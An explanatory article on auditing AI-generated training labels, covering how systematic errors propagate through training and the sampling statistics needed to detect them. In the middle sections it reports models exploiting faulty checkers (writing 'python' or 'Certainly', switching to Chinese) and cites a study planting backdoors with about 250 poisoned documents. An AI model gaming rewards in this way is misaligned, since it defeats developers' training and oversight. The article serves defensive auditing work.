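# Human audit sampling of AI-generated training labels

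## What are AI-generated training labels, and why do systematic falsehoods in them matter most?

A training label is a verdict, score or preference attached to an example so that a model can learn from it. Two examples of labels are "this answer is factually correct" and "the second of these two answers is better". For a long time, people wrote the labels that required judgment, and the cost of their time limited how many labels there were. AI models now write many of them. A labeling model labels the examples, and developers train another model, the successor model, on the result. Checking a million labels at one minute each would take one person about eight years of full-time work, so people called auditors check a sample instead, which is called an audit.

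The use of AI-generated training labels grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and training pushes a model toward the kind they preferred. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes reinforcement learning from AI feedback as the same procedure with AI models in place of the people who compare. An early version was Constitutional AI, which the company Anthropic introduced in 2022. Its developers write down a set of principles, called the constitution. The model answers a prompt, criticises its own answer against the principles and rewrites it, and the developers fine-tune the model on the rewrites. Then the model produces pairs of answers, and a feedback model guided by the same principles picks the better one of each pair. Those picks are AI-generated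 labels. They cost little, and the survey adds that AI evaluators tend to be more consistent than human annotators, who tire. Because of that consistency, however, a labeling model that gets something wrong is likely to get it wrong every time it comes up.

By 2026 the method had spread well beyond preferences about tone and harm. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty reward signals and describes automatic rewards moving from mathematics and code, where a program can compare an answer with a key, into medicine, science and open-ended writing, where a language model acts as the judge. One weak judge in the survey wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria that an answer had failed and rejected 6.8% of those it had met, measured against a panel of stronger models. Some projects have no human labels at all. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision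 encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) trained a small classifier at Intel on 2,818 messages that a language model had written to fit given labels. A second, blind pass removed every message for which it chose a different label, but they point out that it cannot remove an error it shares with the first pass.

AI labels can also be better than the human ones they replace. For years, researchers used *SemCor*, a corpus in which people marked the meaning of each word, to train systems that tell word senses apart. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) relabeled the corpus with a frontier model and retrained three standard systems on it, changing nothing else, and accuracy rose by several points. Since AI labels are not always worse, the reason to audit them has more to do with where their errors fall and what training does to those errors.

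### From one label to a model's behaviour

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) illustrates preference labels with a real pair of responses. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The human rater preferred the second answer. Suppose the rater were instead a labeling model trained mostly on text from before February 2018, when Ramaphosa took office. It would prefer the first answer, adding a false label to the training data.

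In the classic pipeline the label goes first to a reward model, a language model whose output layer the developers have replaced with one that gives a single number, r, for how good an answer is. They fit those numbers to the labels with the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the difference between two scores matters, and the false label widens it in Zuma's favour. Training on that label also shifts the scores of similar answers, because the reward model computes every score from features that many answers share. A single stray label shifts those scores very little, but ten thousand that push in the same direction can shift them substantially.

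In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the successor model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Srivastava and Aggarwal show that, in the ideal solution, an answer's probability after training is proportional to its probability before, multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Because the reward is in the exponent, a moderate bias in the labels can become a strong bias in the model. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, traced such a bias from the preference labels through the reward model to the trained model, and found it amplified at the end.

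Developers can also skip the reward model. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) explains rejection sampling, in which developers generate several answers to a prompt, rank them, and fine-tune on the top-ranked one as if it were a textbook answer. With this method, the false ranking trains the successor model to answer "Jacob Zuma". In other set-ups, the verdict itself, 1 or 0, serves as the reward, and a classifier learns to output the label. Training itself doesn't compare the label with the facts in any of these methods.

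### What an audit measures

An audit makes that comparison for a sample. It starts with a defined set of labels, which might be the whole million or only those that survived an automatic filter, and its result applies only to that set. Someone draws labels from the set at random, so that each has a known chance of selection. For each label drawn, the auditor establishes a reference label, which is the answer the audit treats as true, and counts the original as false if the two differ. Someone then decides whether to train on the labels, reject them, relabel some of them, or check more.

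An audit can count the false labels in a sample, but it cannot show why they are false. Suppose a labeling model names Jacob Zuma as the current president of South Africa. Its training text may be old, it may have misread the question, or it may have the right answer and be withholding it. The auditor sees the same false label in each case. A pattern among the false labels does not establish intent either, because ignorance also produces patterns. A model with outdated training text will be wrong about every office that has changed hands since the text was written. Evidence that a model is lying rather than mistaken has to come from something other than an audit of its labels.

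Suppose a dataset has a million labels that mark answers as factually correct or incorrect, and 1% of the labels, or 10,000, are false. In case A, the false labels are scattered at random across all subjects. In case B, they all fall in one subject that makes up 2% of the data, so half of that subject's 20,000 labels are false. The subject might be who holds public office, and the false labels would be those about offices that changed hands after the labeling model's training text ends. For these offices, the model always marks the previous holder as correct and the current one as incorrect.

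Real label sets will contain both random and systematic errors. Systematic errors are false labels that recur, in the same direction, on examples that share some feature. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) traces random error to ambiguous texts and to randomness in how language models generate output. Its examples of systematic error are a model that scores everything higher than people do and a model that consistently misclassifies certain topics.

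### Why scattered errors average out and patterned ones do not

The difference in damage follows from a short piece of algebra. It is easiest to see with preferences, which leave room for honest disagreement. Let p be the probability that a well-informed judge prefers answer X to answer Y, and flip a fraction e of the labels at random. A label now favours X either because the judge preferred X and the label survived, with probability (1−e)p, or because the judge preferred Y and the label flipped, with probability e(1−p). The sum is

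(1−2e)p + e

Subtracting one half from the expression gives (1−2e)(p−½). As long as e is below one half, 1−2e is positive, so the labels still favour whichever answer the judge favoured, though random flips make the margin smaller.

Gupta and Joshi give a more general version for rewards of 0 and 1, in which wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can have different rates. The useful signal is multiplied by one minus the sum of the two rates, which matches the formula above when both equal e. More data can make up for this loss. Recovering the same precision takes roughly 1/(1−2e)² times as many labels, which is 4% more at an error rate of 1% and nearly three times as many at 20%.

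In case B, 1% of the labels are false because every label is reversed on the affected comparisons and none are reversed elsewhere. With p = 0.8, the labels on 99% of the data favour the better answer 80% of the time, as they should, and those on the remaining 1% favour it 20% of the time. The overall average is 0.794, exactly the same as in case A. The table shows the results of applying the Bradley-Terry formula and the training step to both cases, with a β of 0.5 and a successor model that starts out equally likely to give either answer.

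| | Share of examples | Labels favouring the better answer | Odds in the successor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false labels | 100% | 80.0% | 16 to 1 for the better answer |
| Case A | 100% | 79.4% | 14.9 to 1 for the better answer |
| Case B, unaffected examples | 99% | 80.0% | 16 to 1 for the better answer |
| Case B, affected examples | 1% | 20.0% | 16 to 1 for the worse answer |

This assumes that the reward model can identify the affected questions. If it could recognise the subject but not which offices have changed hands, it would be trained on equal numbers of true and reversed labels. In this milder case, the successor model would learn nothing about that subject from these labels.

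For scores instead of preferences, Srivastava and Aggarwal write the same contrast as an equation:

AI reward = true reward + bias(x)

They contrast it with human feedback, which they model as the true reward plus noise that averages to zero. Averaging over N labels shrinks the noise in proportion to 1/√N. The bias depends on the example x, so collecting more labels doesn't reduce it, and training optimizes for it along with the true reward. Suppose a correct answer deserves 1.0 and a false one 0.6, but the labeling model adds 0.5 to the false one for a familiar name. The false answer then scores 1.1, higher than the correct one. A bias that added the same amount to both answers would cancel, because only the difference between their scores counts, so the harm comes from bias that varies between answers to the same question. Human labels can also be biased, because people share misconceptions,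 and AI labels can also be noisy, because a labeling model can give different answers when run twice. The effect on training depends on whether the errors are systematic, regardless of whether people or models made them.

### What false labels do to the models trained on them

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, tested how a labeling model's errors pass to a classifier trained on its labels. They had two Qwen2.5 language models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, label the texts of four datasets. They then trained a small classifier, RoBERTa, five times on each model's labels and five times on the datasets' own. The source of the labels hardly mattered for film reviews. For political stances in party manifestos, using the larger model's labels lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 71.5%, and lowered a score that weights rare and common classes equally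 from 79.4 to 60.6. The classifier did badly on the same minority classes as the labeling model. Its performance also levelled off early as they added data. This fits their mathematical analysis, which splits the expected error into one part from the gap between AI labels and true ones and another from learning on a finite sample. Extra AI labels reduce only the sampling part. Lu and Smith did not test random errors at the same rate, so their experiment cannot show how much of the loss came from the errors being systematic.

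Khan and Misri ran that comparison. Their classifier, with about 395 million parameters, reads a message and picks an option, such as the department that should handle a ticket. They replaced 548 of the 2,818 training labels, about 20%, with false ones. In one run, each false label was a random wrong option. In the other, it was always the wrong option that classifiers trained on clean labels most often confused with the right one, so a block of login questions was labeled as password questions. They did not change the 1,065 test labels.

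| Training labels | Test accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 86.9% | |
| 20% false, at random | 83.5% | −3.4 points |
| 20% false, patterned | 79.4% | −7.4 points |
| 40% false, at random | 78.1% | −8.7 points |

At the same error rate, patterned errors did more than twice as much damage as random ones, and 20% patterned errors did nearly as much as 40% random ones. These results come from single runs. Khan and Misri also chose the confusable options by looking at the test items, which may exaggerate the gap, and no run separates the effect of concentrating errors on one option from the effect of choosing a confusable one. A much simpler classifier, trained on the same corrupted labels with three runs per condition, also lost more points to patterned errors than to random ones (10.1 versus 6.9 at a 20% error rate, and 35.1 versus 19.5 at 40%).

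Disagreements between real labeling models are far from random, judging by a small count. A model from another family disagreed with the test labels on 3.5% of items, and in 16 of the 33 disagreements over named options it chose the same option that the patterned noise used. Interpolating between their runs, Khan and Misri estimate that errors at that rate would lower performance by 0.1 points if random and 1.3 if patterned.

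Language models trained from scratch behave similarly, at far higher error rates. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, built mathematical corpora in which every problem appears twice, once solved correctly and once wrongly. In one version, each wrong solution contained a random error. In another, all wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. He measured the probability the trained model gave the correct solution as a share of the total it gave that solution and every error the generator could have made. A model that copied frequencies would score 50%. At 86 million parameters, models scored 59.0% when trained with random errors and 48.8% when trained with the consistent rule. When writing out solutions to new problems, they got 52.8% and 35.5% right, respectively.

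The contrast held in models of up to 3 billion parameters, with two exceptions. The smallest models showed no such preference on the main corpus, and models did favor the truth over one consistent false rule of a different design. The experiments also used solutions in a training text, with no labeling model involved. Still, they are relevant to case B, where the affected questions have false labels and no true ones. Krestnikov found that models choosing between the truth and a consistent falsehood prefer whichever is more frequent. Once the consistent falsehood made up 60% of the solutions, the model preferred it in 72% of comparisons.

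Experiments that use a model's own errors test AI labels most closely, because researchers don't have to invent the error pattern. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) trained models on addition problems that the models had answered. When random numbers replaced correct answers, performance stayed robust with up to 80% of the training data corrupted. Self-generated answers of comparable overall accuracy did more harm, with the same amount of data and training.

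In reinforcement learning, the successor model can learn to exploit errors that reward it, and the effects of errors vary most there. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on sums of decimal numbers and introduced faults into an otherwise perfect checker. Random faults, at rates of 20% and 50%, slowed learning but left the final result about the same. Systematic rejections of correct answers mostly had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid what triggered them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, for example, one model began to answer in Chinese. Systematic approvals of wrong answers did more harm. When the checker passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", Gupta and Joshi report that success on the first attempt stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the word was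 "python", the model began writing imitation code with an arbitrary number at the end, and success fell to 0.6%.

The error rates in these runs were not equal, and could not have been kept equal, because the models changed them as they learned. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that accepted wrong answers close to the true value on either side, and another that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start but produced the worse model.

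A model can write "python" in reply to anything, so that kind of fault affects all of its behaviour. But the false labels in case B concern only one subject, and the successor model does not choose its questions. Gupta and Joshi find that when errors are tied to inputs in this way, accuracy erodes gradually or the harm stays bounded. In one study they cite, wrong reference answers taken from a model's own mistakes lowered scores across five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all were.

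Bounded harm is also easy to miss. A successor model that reproduced every false label in case B, and was otherwise perfect, would give the wrong name for half the public offices anyone asked about. Yet it would lose only one point on a test with the same mix of subjects, which is about the sampling error of a test the size of Khan and Misri's. If the test answers came from the same labeling model, the successor would lose no points.

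### Where random errors do harm

Random errors still do harm, because the right answer is only guaranteed to keep its lead given enough labels and enough training, and real projects have limited amounts of both. Gupta and Joshi report that under a fixed training budget, or with a penalty on drifting from the starting model, random errors lower the final result as well as delaying it. In one such study the losses ran from 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model, though part of that may reflect an unusual training set-up. Nobody has a good explanation for why models differ. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, against 75.9% without flips, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped. The survey acknowledges that its evidence is lopsided, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

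Random errors can distort a model's confidence scores more than patterned errors do. In Khan and Misri's runs, the classifier's average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy with clean labels. With 20% false labels, it was 12.3 points below accuracy when the errors were random and 7.2 points below when they were patterned. This would affect anyone who uses such scores to decide which cases a person should review.

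All these rates are far above the 1% of case A. In the closest run, Khan and Misri made 10% of labels false at random. Accuracy changed by 0.2 points, with an interval that includes a loss of up to 1.7 points. At a tenth of that rate, the average effect should be very small. The exception is a fact that occurs only once in the training data. If its only label is one of the 10,000 false ones, there are no correct labels on that fact to offset it.

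## How many labels must be checked to find false ones?

The number depends on whether the auditor wants to find at least one false label, estimate the error rate, or decide whether to train on a batch of labels or send it back. If 1% of a million labels are false, finding at least one takes about 300 checks, and a useful estimate of the error rate takes several thousand. A decision on a batch usually takes a few hundred.

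The calculations below assume a simple random sample, in which every label has the same chance of selection, and an auditor who never makes a mistake. Real auditors make mistakes, and it sometimes helps to check some labels more often than others, but both complications are easier to understand after the simple case.

### Seeing at least one false label

Let p be the error rate. A label drawn at random is true with probability 1−p. If the auditor draws n labels from a large set, the probability that all of them are true is (1−p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of seeing at least one false label is therefore

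1 − (1−p)^n

At an error rate of 1%, this comes to 63% for 100 checks and 95% for 299. To find the number of checks for a given level of confidence, set the chance of seeing no false label to the risk the auditor will tolerate, here 5%, and solve for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1−p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The value of ln(0.05) is very close to −3, and for small p the value of ln(1−p) is close to −p, so n is roughly 3/p.

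| Error rate | Checks for 95% confidence | Checks for 99% confidence | Working time for 95%, at one minute a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 1 hour |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 50 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 500 hours |

If the error rate is ten times lower, an auditor needs ten times as many checks. In every row, the sample for 95% confidence contains about three false labels on average and has a 5% chance of containing none. An auditor who needs to find only one false label can stop as soon as one appears, which takes 100 checks on average at an error rate of 1%.

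The same calculation applies to any rare event. Kaur (2026) used it in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* for tests in which people try to draw harmful answers out of a model, and got the same sample sizes of 299, 2,995 and 29,956 for harm rates of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. Seven of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed had at least 299 prompts. The largest had 2,100, which is too few for a harm rate of 0.1%.

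### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the auditor checks n labels and finds no errors. If the error rate were above 3/n, this would happen less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is an upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit is 1% after 300 clean checks and 0.1% after 3,000. It reaches zero only if the auditor checks every label.

The number three is for 95% confidence. For 99% it is 4.6, and for 90% it is 2.3. *SignalCount* (2026) uses the 90% version in a service that estimates how many records in a collection match a description. When a sample contains no match, the service returns an estimate of zero and an upper limit, so that the screen can show "fewer than" some number. Kaur recommends that AI companies also report an upper limit when a safety test finds no harmful answers. For example, a company that finds no harmful answers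 to 520 prompts can calculate an upper limit of 0.57% at 95% confidence from numbers it already has.

If thirty checks find no false labels, the upper limit on the share of false labels is 10%. This limit is easy to mistake for an estimate of that share, but it mostly reflects the small sample. Drug regulators ask for the rule of three when a trial has not shown a particular side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make some unobserved side effects look more frequent than they are.

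If at least 1% of the labels in a set are false, an audit of 300 will find at least one false label at least 95% of the time. This does not mean that, after 300 clean checks, the error rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%. How much a clean sample should change someone's mind depends on what they believed before and which error rates they are comparing. Kaur worked this out for 520 trials. A clean result is nearly 14 times as likely at an error rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, because a sample of that size would probably be clean at either rate.

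Finding one false label is even less informative about the error rate. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens*, a guide to disease surveillance, explains that if every test is negative, officials can conclude that the disease is rarer than the threshold they chose, but a single positive test does not show that it is more common than that. Similarly, an audit of 299 labels has a 26% chance of finding a false one even if the error rate is just 0.1%. An auditor who found one would still not know whether the error rate was ten times lower than the 1% they were worried about.

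### When the size of the dataset matters

The formula contains no term for the size of the dataset, which surprises many people. It treats each draw as if the earlier ones had not changed the set, and that is nearly true when the sample is a small part of it. The exact version takes account of the fact that an auditor does not check the same label twice. If N labels include d false ones, the chance that a sample of n misses all of them is

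(1 − n/N) × (1 − n/(N−1)) × … × (1 − n/(N−d+1))

with one factor for each false label. In a batch of 1,000 labels with 10 false ones, 258 checks are enough for 95% confidence instead of 299. In larger sets with the same error rate, the saving all but disappears.

The situation is very different if the number of false labels stays fixed as the dataset grows:

| Labels in the set | Checks needed if 1% are false | Checks needed if 250 are false |
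|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 294 | 118 |
| 100,000 | 298 | 1,190 |
| 1,000,000 | 299 | 11,910 |
| 10,000,000 | 299 | 119,113 |

If a set of N labels contains 250 false ones, an auditor who checks n labels has a chance close to (1 − n/N)^250 of missing them all. That chance depends on n/N, the share of the set checked. For a 95% chance of finding at least one false label, the auditor must check about 1.2% of the set, whatever its size. The share rises to 26% if there are ten false labels, and to 95% if there is one.

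A developer would care about the absolute number of false labels if a fixed number could do damage regardless of the dataset's size. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports a case of this with malicious documents. The researchers added them to the training text of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to plant backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. About 250 documents compromised all the models to a similar degree, although the largest had more than 20 times as much clean training data as the smallest. The researchers saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

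Those documents were part of a deliberate attack, and there is no reason to think that 250 accidental errors by a labeling model would have a similar effect. But the 1% row in the earlier table is a poor guide for someone worried about an attack, because an audit of 299 labels would have only a 7% chance of including any of 250 planted labels in a million. Raising that chance to 95% would require 11,910 checks, which would take one person about five weeks.

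### Estimating the error rate

The simplest estimate of the error rate is the share of false labels in the sample. If 3 of 300 labels are false, the estimate is 1%. A second sample of 300 might easily contain 1 or 6 false labels, so the estimate needs a range around it, called a confidence interval.

Many textbooks teach the Wald interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. It works badly when errors are rare. If 1 label in a sample of 100 is false, the interval runs from −0.95% to 2.95%, and if none are false, it runs from zero to zero. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) advises against it for this reason, since people running annotation projects want low error rates, and recommends the exact interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934.

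The Clopper-Pearson interval comes from two questions about the k false labels in the sample. How low could the true rate be before k or more false labels became a surprise? And how high could it be before k or fewer became a surprise? For 95% confidence, "a surprise" means a result with a probability of 2.5%:

P(k or more false labels, at the lower limit) = 0.025

P(k or fewer false labels, at the upper limit) = 0.025

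Solving the equations numerically for 3 false labels in 300 gives limits of 0.2% and 2.9%. If an auditor finds no false labels and puts the whole 5% on the upper side, the second equation gives the rule of three. The intervals are designed so that at least 95% of them, and often somewhat more, contain the true rate across repeated audits. The table shows what an auditor could conclude from samples in which exactly 1% of the labels are false.

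| Labels checked | False labels found | 95% interval for the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 300 | 3 | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

Klie and colleagues made similar calculations for a batch of 1,000 labels, using a version of the interval that accounts for the batch's limited size. If the true error rate is 5%, checking 100 labels gives an estimate of 5% plus or minus 4 points, and checking 200 narrows the margin to 2.75 points. They consider estimates from samples of this size too imprecise to be useful. They also found that few annotation projects reported an error rate, and those that did gave a single number without an interval or a reason for the sample size.

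Some recent projects do choose the sample size deliberately. In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026), an AI agent labeled the records and the researchers checked a random sample of 293, the size a standard formula gives for 95% confidence and a margin of 5 points. That margin is fine for a proportion near one half, but for an error rate of 1% it would not distinguish a very good set of labels from a mediocre one. In practice the interval would be narrower because rare events vary less, but 3 false labels in 293 would still be consistent with an error rate anywhere from 0.2% to about 3%.

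It helps to state the margin as a share of the error rate itself. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, sets out the calculation. For a proportion p in a large population, and a relative margin r, the number of checks is approximately

n = 1.96² × (1−p) / (r² × p)

In Stevenson's example, a cattle disease is expected in 15% of animals, and estimating that figure to within a fifth of its value, or 3 percentage points, requires testing 545 animals. For a million labels with a 1% error rate, the same relative margin is 0.2 percentage points, and the formula gives about 9,400 checks after a small correction for the size of the set. That is more than thirty times as many as it takes to see one false label. Halving the margin requires nearly four times as many checks.

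All of these intervals assume that the auditor fixes the number of checks in advance. If the auditor instead looks at the interval along the way and stops when it seems good enough, the final interval will miss the true rate more than 5% of the time, because each look is another chance to stop on a misleading result. An auditor who wants to be able to stop at any time can use a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each check, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate.

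*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever et al., 2026) builds its confidence sequence from bets. For each candidate error rate, the method keeps two running totals that start at 1. One tends to grow if the true rate is higher than the candidate, the other if it is lower. Each check multiplies each total by a factor that would average 1 if the candidate were the true rate. In that case, each total has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40. The method discards a candidate once either total reaches 40, so the chance of ever discarding the true rate is at most 2 in 40, or 5%. The remaining candidates form the 95% confidence interval.

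They tested this on 33,403 species labels from a conservation project in Kenya, aiming for a margin of 2 points at 95.5% confidence. An older confidence sequence needed a median of 4,021 checks. Serfling's inequality, which gives a guaranteed interval for a sample fixed in advance, needed 4,154. The Wald interval needed 1,481, calculated with the true variance, which an auditor would not know. Their own method needed 814 with random sampling. It uses each record's label and camera station to predict the errors among the unchecked labels from those already checked, and corrects the prediction with every new check.

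On CleanCoNLL, a corrected dataset of names in news articles where few labels were false, the new method needed 293 checks and the Wald interval needed 119. Serfling's inequality still needed 4,670, because it doesn't account for the lower variance of rare errors. But a margin of 2 points is very wide for a dataset with so few errors. In case A or case B, it would be twice the error rate.

Poor predictions mean the auditor must check more labels, but they don't make the interval wrong. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested this in a related method, which combines the verdicts of several AI judges with human checks chosen at random. In one test, the researchers took about 8% of the examples and reversed a signal that all the judges relied on. The intervals remained valid because validity comes from the random human checks,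 while the quality of the judges only affects how many checks the method needs.

### Accepting or rejecting a batch

A developer who receives a batch of labels often only has to decide whether to use it, and doesn't need to know whether the error rate is 0.8% or 1.2%. Acceptance sampling is a method for making that decision. It came out of telephone manufacturing at Bell Laboratories, where Harold Dodge and Harry Romig first published a plan in *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929). It became famous in the Second World War, when the US military used it on ammunition. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* explains that the military couldn't test every bullet because there would be none left to ship, but shipping them all untested could have been disastrous in battle.

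A sampling plan needs two error rates and two risks. A batch at the lower, acceptable error rate should usually pass, and a batch at the higher, unacceptable rate should usually fail. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a batch at the acceptable rate, which means redoing good work. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a batch at the unacceptable rate and training on it. The plan doesn't ensure that a batch with an error rate between the two will usually pass or usually fail.

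In single sampling, the auditor checks n labels and accepts the batch if at most c are false. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) works through an example with a batch of 1,000 pieces. The plans in the table below all have the same consumer's risk, a 10% chance of passing a batch with 3% defects. They differ in how often they fail good batches, which in this example come from a process that averages 0.45% defects. When a batch fails, someone inspects the rest of it.

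| Pieces checked | Defects allowed | Chance that a good lot fails | Average pieces inspected per lot, including failed lots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 125 | 1 | 10.9% | 220 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 210 | 3 | 1.6% | 223 |
| 325 | 6 | under 0.1% | 325 |

The plan with the smallest sample requires the most inspection overall, because it fails more than a quarter of good lots, which must then be inspected in full. Checking 170 pieces and allowing two defects requires the least. A developer who rejects a batch of labels whenever the auditor finds a single false one is using the plan in the top row, and will often redo labels that were good enough.

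Double sampling is meant to save work when a batch is clearly good or clearly bad. The auditor checks a first sample and accepts the batch if it has very few false labels, or rejects it if it has many. If the result falls in between, the auditor checks a second sample and decides based on the total number of false labels in both.

Sequential sampling takes this idea to its limit, with the auditor deciding after every check whether to accept, reject or continue. Abraham Wald developed the basic test during the Second World War. The auditor keeps a running ratio of the probability of the results so far at the unacceptable error rate to their probability at the acceptable one. If the acceptable rate is 1% and the unacceptable rate is 3%, each false label multiplies the ratio by 3, because it is three times as probable at 3% as at 1%. Each true label multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98.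 With a producer's risk of 1% and a consumer's risk of 10%, the auditor rejects the batch when the ratio reaches 90 and accepts it when the ratio falls to 0.101.

With these numbers, the auditor can accept the labels after finding 113 true ones in a row. Each false label adds about 54 checks to that total. The auditor can reject the labels if five of the first 53 checked are false.

Klie and colleagues brought acceptance sampling to data annotation and tried it on two datasets whose errors other researchers had already counted. In CoNLL 2003, a collection of news sentences with names marked, 217 of 3,380 sentences (6.4%) contain an error. In IMDB, a collection of film reviews marked as positive or negative, 499 of 24,799 labels (2.0%) are false. Their strict settings are those in the example above. Their relaxed settings have an acceptable rate of 2%, an unacceptable rate of 5%, a producer's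 risk of 5% and a consumer's risk of 20%. They ran each plan 1,000 times. A curtailed plan has extra rules for stopping early. The double version stops during the second sample once there are too many errors to accept, and the sequential version never goes beyond the size of the single sample.

| Average number of checks | CoNLL 2003, strict | CoNLL 2003, relaxed | IMDB, strict | IMDB, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
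| Single sampling | 585 | 278 | 682 | 305 |
| Double sampling, full | 720 | 314 | 758 | 350 |
| Double sampling, curtailed | 361 | 185 | 683 | 348 |
| Sequential sampling, full | 92 | 92 | 627 | 620 |
| Sequential sampling, curtailed | 92 | 98 | 462 | 155 |
| Confidence interval, planned for the acceptable rate | 803 | 288 | 992 | 260 |
| Confidence interval, planned for the unacceptable rate | 1,389 | 443 | 1,993 | 501 |

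Sequential sampling saved the most on CoNLL 2003, where it reduced the strict plan from 585 checks to 92. The error rate there is 6.4%, far above either unacceptable rate, so false labels soon push the ratio to the limit for rejection. On IMDB with strict settings, the curtailed version saved about a third of the checks and the full version only 8%. IMDB's error rate of 2% is halfway between the acceptable 1% and the unacceptable 3%, so the few false labels raise the ratio by almost exactly as much as the many true labels lower it, and the test can run for a long time without reaching either limit. The plans also disagreed on the verdict for IMDB under these settings.

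With relaxed settings, IMDB's error rate is almost exactly the acceptable rate. Compared with single sampling, the curtailed version took about half as many checks (155) and the full version took twice as many (620). The 620 is strange because Wald's standard approximation gives an average of about 110 checks for these settings. It is probably due more to how the full version was built than to sequential checking in general.

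Full double sampling took more checks than single sampling in all four columns, so a second sample helps only if the auditor can stop partway through it. The table makes the comparison with confidence intervals look clearer than it is. Klie and colleagues planned the intervals for a margin of 1 point under the strict settings and 2 points under the relaxed ones, and an auditor who does those checks learns the approximate error rate as well as whether the batch is good enough. In the last column, the interval planned for the acceptable rate took 260 checks, fewer than the 305 for single sampling.

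An accepted batch can still be bad. Under the strict settings, up to 10% of batches with a 3% error rate will pass, as will at least 99% of those with a 1% error rate. If half of all incoming batches have a 3% error rate and the rest have 1%, about 9% of accepted batches could be bad. If nine in ten incoming batches have a 3% error rate, nearly half of accepted batches could be bad. The sampling plan controls how often a bad batch passes, but the share of accepted batches that are bad also depends on how good the labeling model is.

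### Whether the errors have to be independent

According to Klie and colleagues, all these methods rely on the assumption that errors occur independently. Systematic errors violate this assumption. Whether the formulas still hold depends on how the auditor draws the sample.

Whether the false labels are scattered or concentrated affects the chance of finding one if the auditor draws labels in bunches. Suppose the million labels come in files of 20, each about a single subject, and the auditor picks 15 files at random and checks all 300 labels in them. In case A, where the false labels are scattered, the chance of seeing at least one is still 95%. In case B, where they all lie in a subject that makes up 2% of the data, the auditor will see one only if at least one of the 15 files is about that subject, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.98^15, or 26%. For the same reason, Klie and colleagues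 recommend sampling whole sentences, and counting each as one item, when the labels within a sentence depend on each other.

If the auditor draws every label separately and at random, the arrangement of the errors makes no difference to the chance of finding one. In case A, each draw has a 1% chance of being false. In case B, a draw has a 2% chance of landing in the affected subject, and half the labels there are false:

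0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01

So each draw again has a 1% chance of finding a false label, and in both cases the chance of finding at least one in 299 draws is 1 − 0.99^299, or 95%. The average number of false labels in the sample is also the same, about three. Both sets would pass even the strict acceptance plan at least 99% of the time, since the plan's acceptable error rate is 1%.

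## How many checks does it take to tell a pattern from scattered mistakes?

Recognising a pattern takes about twice as many checks as finding one false label, and the auditor must also be able to see what the false labels have in common. A single false label looks the same in case A, where the errors are scattered, as in case B, where they all concern one subject. The auditor can tell the two cases apart when the second and third false labels concern the same subject as the first.

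Suppose an auditor draws labels at random from the whole set and stops at the third false one. At an error rate of 1%, this takes 300 checks on average, and 628 are enough 95% of the time.

| False labels the auditor wants to see | Checks for 95% probability if the pattern makes 1% of all labels false | Checks if it makes 0.1% false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 2 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 3 | 628 | about 6,300 |
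| 5 | 913 | about 9,200 |

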